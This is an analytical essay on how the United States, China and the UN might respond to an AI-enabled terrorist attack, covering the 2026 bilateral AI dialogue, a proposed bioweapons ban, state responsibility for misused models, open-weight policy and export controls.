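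Those estimates concern the chance of an epidemic, not how governments would respond. Commentators predict responses, as the Breaking Defense article did, but forecasts would be more useful if they gave the probability of a specific event. For example, experts could estimate the chance that the Security Council adopts a Chapter VII resolution within 90 days of an AI-enabled attack that kills more than 1,000 people. They could give separate estimates for an attack with no state ties and one with some evidence of Chinese or Russian help.

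It would be hard to tell whether anyone was good at such forecasts, because nobody can score them unless an attack happens. At a risk of 1.5% a year, the average wait would be about 67 years. Attacks that kill 1,000 people should be more common than epidemics that kill 100,000, but they would still be rare.

Forecasters could practise by predicting how states will respond to ordinary terrorist attacks, which happen often enough to test forecasters' accuracy. They could predict whether the Security Council will condemn an attack within three days, or whether the attacked state's government will blame another state within a month. A good record on such questions would be a better reason to trust a forecaster than reputation, though it would not guarantee a good forecast after an AI-enabled attack.

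### What invented attacks leave out

Surveys are best at capturing people's first reactions. A respondent who has just watched a report of a train crash is in some ways like a voter on the first evening after a real attack. But respondents know their answers will not start a war, and they have not lost a relative or queued for medicine. Shandler's team also excluded people who had recently experienced trauma, for good ethical reasons, so the sample lacked some of the people most like those who would live through a real attack.

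Exercises put a little more pressure on participants, because other players can object to what they propose. But a player who promises to share vaccine does not have to defend that promise to angry voters. Players may also repeat what they remember from real events. The 2024 players knew what had happened during COVID-19, which may partly explain their worries about supplies.

Secrecy is harder to reproduce in an exercise. Atlantic Storm had observers from many governments and newspapers, and the BBC broadcast a report on it three days later. In a real crisis, the American president would have intelligence that the French president had not seen, and the two would argue about it in private. The AI exercises also removed most of the doubt about who was responsible. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's scenario, within a month of the opening stage, authorities had identified the group and confirmed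 that it used AI tools. Real investigators do not always identify the attackers, let alone establish which tools they used.

The largest omission in these exercises and surveys is probably how responses change over time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's exercise skipped from August 2026 to August 2027, while the imagined death toll rose from fewer than 10,000 to 60 million. Governments would have spent that year competing for medical supplies, closing borders and arguing about who had let the attack happen, but the players saw only the result. Surveys also miss this, since a single interview cannot show whether people still want to retaliate after six months of war or a second wave of disease.

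An exercise could test some of this fairly cheaply. The organisers could give the American and Chinese teams different evidence about who was responsible, some of it false, and let each team decide what to show the other. Several months later, they could bring the same players back and give them new evidence and less vaccine than they had promised each other. The organisers could then see which promises the teams kept.

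## What governments have said and agreed about AI in terrorists' hands

Agreements that look weak before an attack can be useful afterwards. The Security Council wrote Resolution 1373 within 17 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because it could borrow from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified by the day of the attacks. After an AI-enabled attack, governments would likewise start from the drafts and contacts they already had. The United States and China created some in 2026 but have published very little about them.

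### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. The two governments described the results differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | A planned protocol on "best practices" to keep AI models from non-state actors, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
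| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next session by November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next session in November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | No major military action by AI without human involvement, according to Bessent | Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks |

The official record doesn't support some outlets' reports that the leaders signed an AI pact in May. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue. Two months later, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration. The leaders therefore seem to have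 agreed in May only to talk, and Bessent described what he hoped the talks would achieve.

US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the two countries' leaders then agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which say the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The quoted passages don't mention terrorists or non-state actors. The White House also announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

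Bessent's protocol had still not appeared by November. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could help keep dangerous models from terrorists, but it is much less than a protocol for doing so.

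BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement at Shenzhen, but the Chinese readout, in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention one. The readout records only that Xi wanted more coordination on AI risks, that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", and that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their whole relationship. Bessent described the agreement on military decisions in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement resembles Xi and Joe Biden's 2024 agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and it would do nothing to stop a private group.

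It isn't clear whether the November dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the session as due. Neither the Chinese readout nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview mentions it, although the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

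### Whether the incident channel would help

The channel is the most practical result of the year, but its use after an attack would depend on details that neither government has published. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. It is also unclear who would staff it.

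Bessent has described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This would work if an American company noticed a customer planning an attack on a Chinese city, but China would have nothing to report if a group ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computer. If American intelligence found that plot first, a warning to Beijing would also be a complaint about a Chinese product.

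Either side can also decline to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments have since agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if Washington were considering retaliation.

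Another weakness is that the AI talks depend on the trade talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the May summit, the trade teams had taken over most of the coordination on AI, and one practical reason is that they meet often. But the current trade arrangement runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks as well. Trade officials also don't investigate terrorists, so intelligence services and police would need their own channel after an attack.

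### The proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's meeting with Trump in Washington. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states assess what the most advanced models can do.

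OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring AI capabilities and for fast reporting of incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted governments to agree on what counts as an incident. Without an agreed definition, two governments could both promise to report incidents and report different things.

A ban that covered only the weapons would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already apply to them whatever tools people use. It would add more if it also required governments to make developers test models before release, block dangerous requests and report serious attempts at misuse, but those duties would be much harder to agree on. Amodei has a commercial interest in the ban's details, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from rules that mainly restricted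 open-weight competitors.

The briefers have no vote in the Council, and any of the five permanent members could veto a binding ban. At a Council debate in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that Trump himself was still opposed at the time of the Shenzhen summit. But a ban on a use of AI that is already illegal need not regulate the models themselves, and Trump has called for stronger enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States could plausibly support such a ban while opposing any duties for developers.

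China would prefer to negotiate at the UN. Its foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, when asked whether dialogue with Washington was enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Russia's representative questioned whether AI belonged in the Security Council when the Council first discussed it in July 2023, and wanted specialised bodies to debate it, perhaps for years. Russia has more recently proposed a protocol on terrorists' use of technology, which would go through the cybercrime treaty rather than the Council.

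Britain chaired that first meeting and in November 2023 hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and France signed a declaration expressing particular concern about misuse of AI in biotechnology and cyber security. The United States and China have therefore already accepted wording close to what a Council resolution would need. Russia did not attend the summit. France hosted a later summit in February 2025, and China signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to. France has a reason to resist strict limits on open-weight models because Mistral, a leading French AI company, publishes them.

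### When the AI model comes from a rival country

After an AI-enabled attack, investigators might find that the attackers had relied on a model from the United States or China. The hijackers of September 2001 used knives and American airliners, which no rival power had supplied. The AI developer's government would not automatically be responsible, because international law doesn't normally treat a private company's conduct as the state's own. The victim state would have to argue that the developer's government had failed to prevent harm from its territory.

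The main precedent is the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court held that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate other states' rights, but that controlling a territory doesn't by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. Later rulings treat such duties as requiring reasonable effort, not success. A state that breaches these duties may owe compensation or face proportionate countermeasures, such as suspended trade obligations, but the breach alone does not justify an armed attack.

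Suppose attackers kill several hundred people in Shanghai with help from a closed model that an American company runs on its own servers. China would probably blame the company first, and then the American government for not regulating it. Washington would reply that the company's rules prohibited such use and that the attackers had evaded its safeguards.

China's legal claim would depend on what American officials knew. If the company had told the FBI about the account weeks earlier and nobody had acted or warned China, the claim would be fairly strong. If only the company knew, the claim would be much weaker, because the company's knowledge isn't the government's. The evidence would be in the United States, and the company would be reluctant to show Chinese investigators how its safeguards worked. The two countries have had an agreement on legal assistance since 2001, but it lets either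 refuse a request that would harm its security. Many people in China would see a refusal as a cover-up, even if there were good reasons for it.

If terrorists who had downloaded an open-weight Chinese model attacked an American city, many American politicians would blame Beijing. Bessent already speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. China requires companies to register many public AI services with its regulators, so politicians could easily claim that the government had approved the model. China could answer that registration applies to services inside China, that the company had published the model for everyone, and that the attackers alone chose how to use it.

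The United States would have a weak legal case on these facts. The attackers would have run the model on their own computer, perhaps in a third country, and China would have known nothing of their plans. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles in 2001 on preventing harm across borders, but they cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences, a description that hardly fits publishing a file.

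The American case would be stronger if Chinese officials had seen tests showing that the model could help people make biological weapons and had allowed its publication anyway. China could not claim that the danger was unforeseen, because an official Chinese AI safety framework warned in 2024 that AI could help non-experts obtain such weapons. A partial precedent is the 1872 arbitration that ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million over warships that British shipyards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, despite American warnings. However, Britain had agreed beforehand to the standard the arbitrators applied, and the shipyards had a known customer that was at war.

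The United States might not want to establish that governments are responsible for the misuse of models their companies publish. American companies publish open-weight models too, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encourages them to, so the next claim could be against the United States. It would be safer to accuse China politically, impose sanctions and stay out of court.

**A model altered by unknown people.** The attackers might instead have used a model that somebody had stripped of its safeguards, retrained and posted anonymously. Such a model could combine work from several countries, and a government could trace it to whichever one it preferred to blame. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that it had made by retraining versions of Llama, a model from the American company Meta. A month later the American company Perplexity released a DeepSeek model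 that it had altered to remove Chinese censorship.

A model's ancestry is also poor evidence of who was behind an attack. Suppose a group working for China would choose a model of Chinese origin 90% of the time, and a group with no link to China would choose one 60% of the time, because such models are popular. Finding a Chinese model would then multiply the odds of Chinese involvement by only 1.5. An investigator who had put the probability at 5% should raise it to about 7%.

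Neither the original developer's government nor the government of whoever altered the model would be clearly responsible without evidence that it knew of the danger. The strongest claim might be against a country whose officials learned that a website there was distributing a dangerous version of the model and did nothing. A government that receives a specific warning through the incident channel can't later plead ignorance. That is a good reason to send warnings, but it may make governments less eager to receive them.

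### The dispute over open-weight models

The case for cooperation on open-weight models is that if either country lets a company publish a dangerous model, terrorists could use it. Both governments would be safer if neither allowed such models to be published, and they could start by blocking only the small category of models that fail an agreed test.

James Lewis, a longtime Washington analyst of technology and security, considers agreements on AI premature. He has a point, since governments still can't measure well how much a model helps an attacker, and a limit based on today's tests could soon be too strict or too loose. They would also struggle to check compliance, because a company can train a model without foreign inspectors knowing what it can do. But waiting is especially risky with open-weight models, because a government can tighten a weak rule later but can't recall a model that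 people have already copied.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, want talks to stay technical. Engineers can compare test methods without settling who leads in AI or what happens to Taiwan, and their work is less likely to stop when leaders quarrel. Training data is one promising topic. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats before training a model, and found that later attempts to teach it that material were much less successful. The model could still use such information when somebody supplied it, so filtering is only a partial defence. Developers in both countries could adopt it without showing each other their models.

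Negotiators in technical talks can't decide whether a company may publish a model that fails a test. Blocking publication would lose the company users and the country influence, so it needs political approval. China has more to lose from such a limit than it did a few years ago. According to Asia Times (2026), it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Many of those countries value models they can run cheaply and adapt without a foreign company's permission. They could fairly see a US-Chinese limit as two rich suppliers deciding what everyone else may have.

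The technical approach therefore seems better before an attack, provided the engineers also prepare something for leaders to adopt later. A shared test for biological misuse, with an agreed score above which neither country would allow publication, would be useful even if both governments left the limit voluntary at first.

### Joint limits or new export bans

After an attack, governments would probably impose new bans first, because they can do so without other countries' agreement. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for certain exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Since the US government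 was willing to tighten controls in the week of a friendly summit, it would hardly hesitate to do so after an attack involving a Chinese model.

Such bans would do little against terrorists. Chip controls may slow the development of future Chinese models, but they don't affect those already published, which can run on hardware people own. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would mostly stop law-abiding users. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect further American controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, which would leave Washington with less to offer in a later bargain.

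An attack could also speed up the AI race between the United States and China. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, and people who agree with him would see an attack as proof. Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the same article, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. But she was speaking before any attack, and hundreds of deaths could make leaders willing to try joint action they had considered too difficult.

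The dispute over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, may be the best guide to what would follow. Private traffickers make much of it from Chinese chemicals. The United States has long blamed China for not controlling the supply, while China has blamed American demand. China put all fentanyl-type drugs under control in 2019, suspended counternarcotics talks in 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and resumed cooperation in late 2023. Trump imposed tariffs over fentanyl in 2025. In September 2026 the White House welcomed Chinese controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl.

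In that dispute, China tightened its own laws under American pressure, and both governments used cooperation as leverage. They could handle AI models similarly, with separate national rules that gradually become more alike. But China can inspect a chemical factory and stop the next shipment, whereas an open-weight model can be copied abroad indefinitely after a single release. If cooperation were suspended for 15 months, as it was over Taiwan, a company could in that time publish a model that neither government would want terrorists to have.
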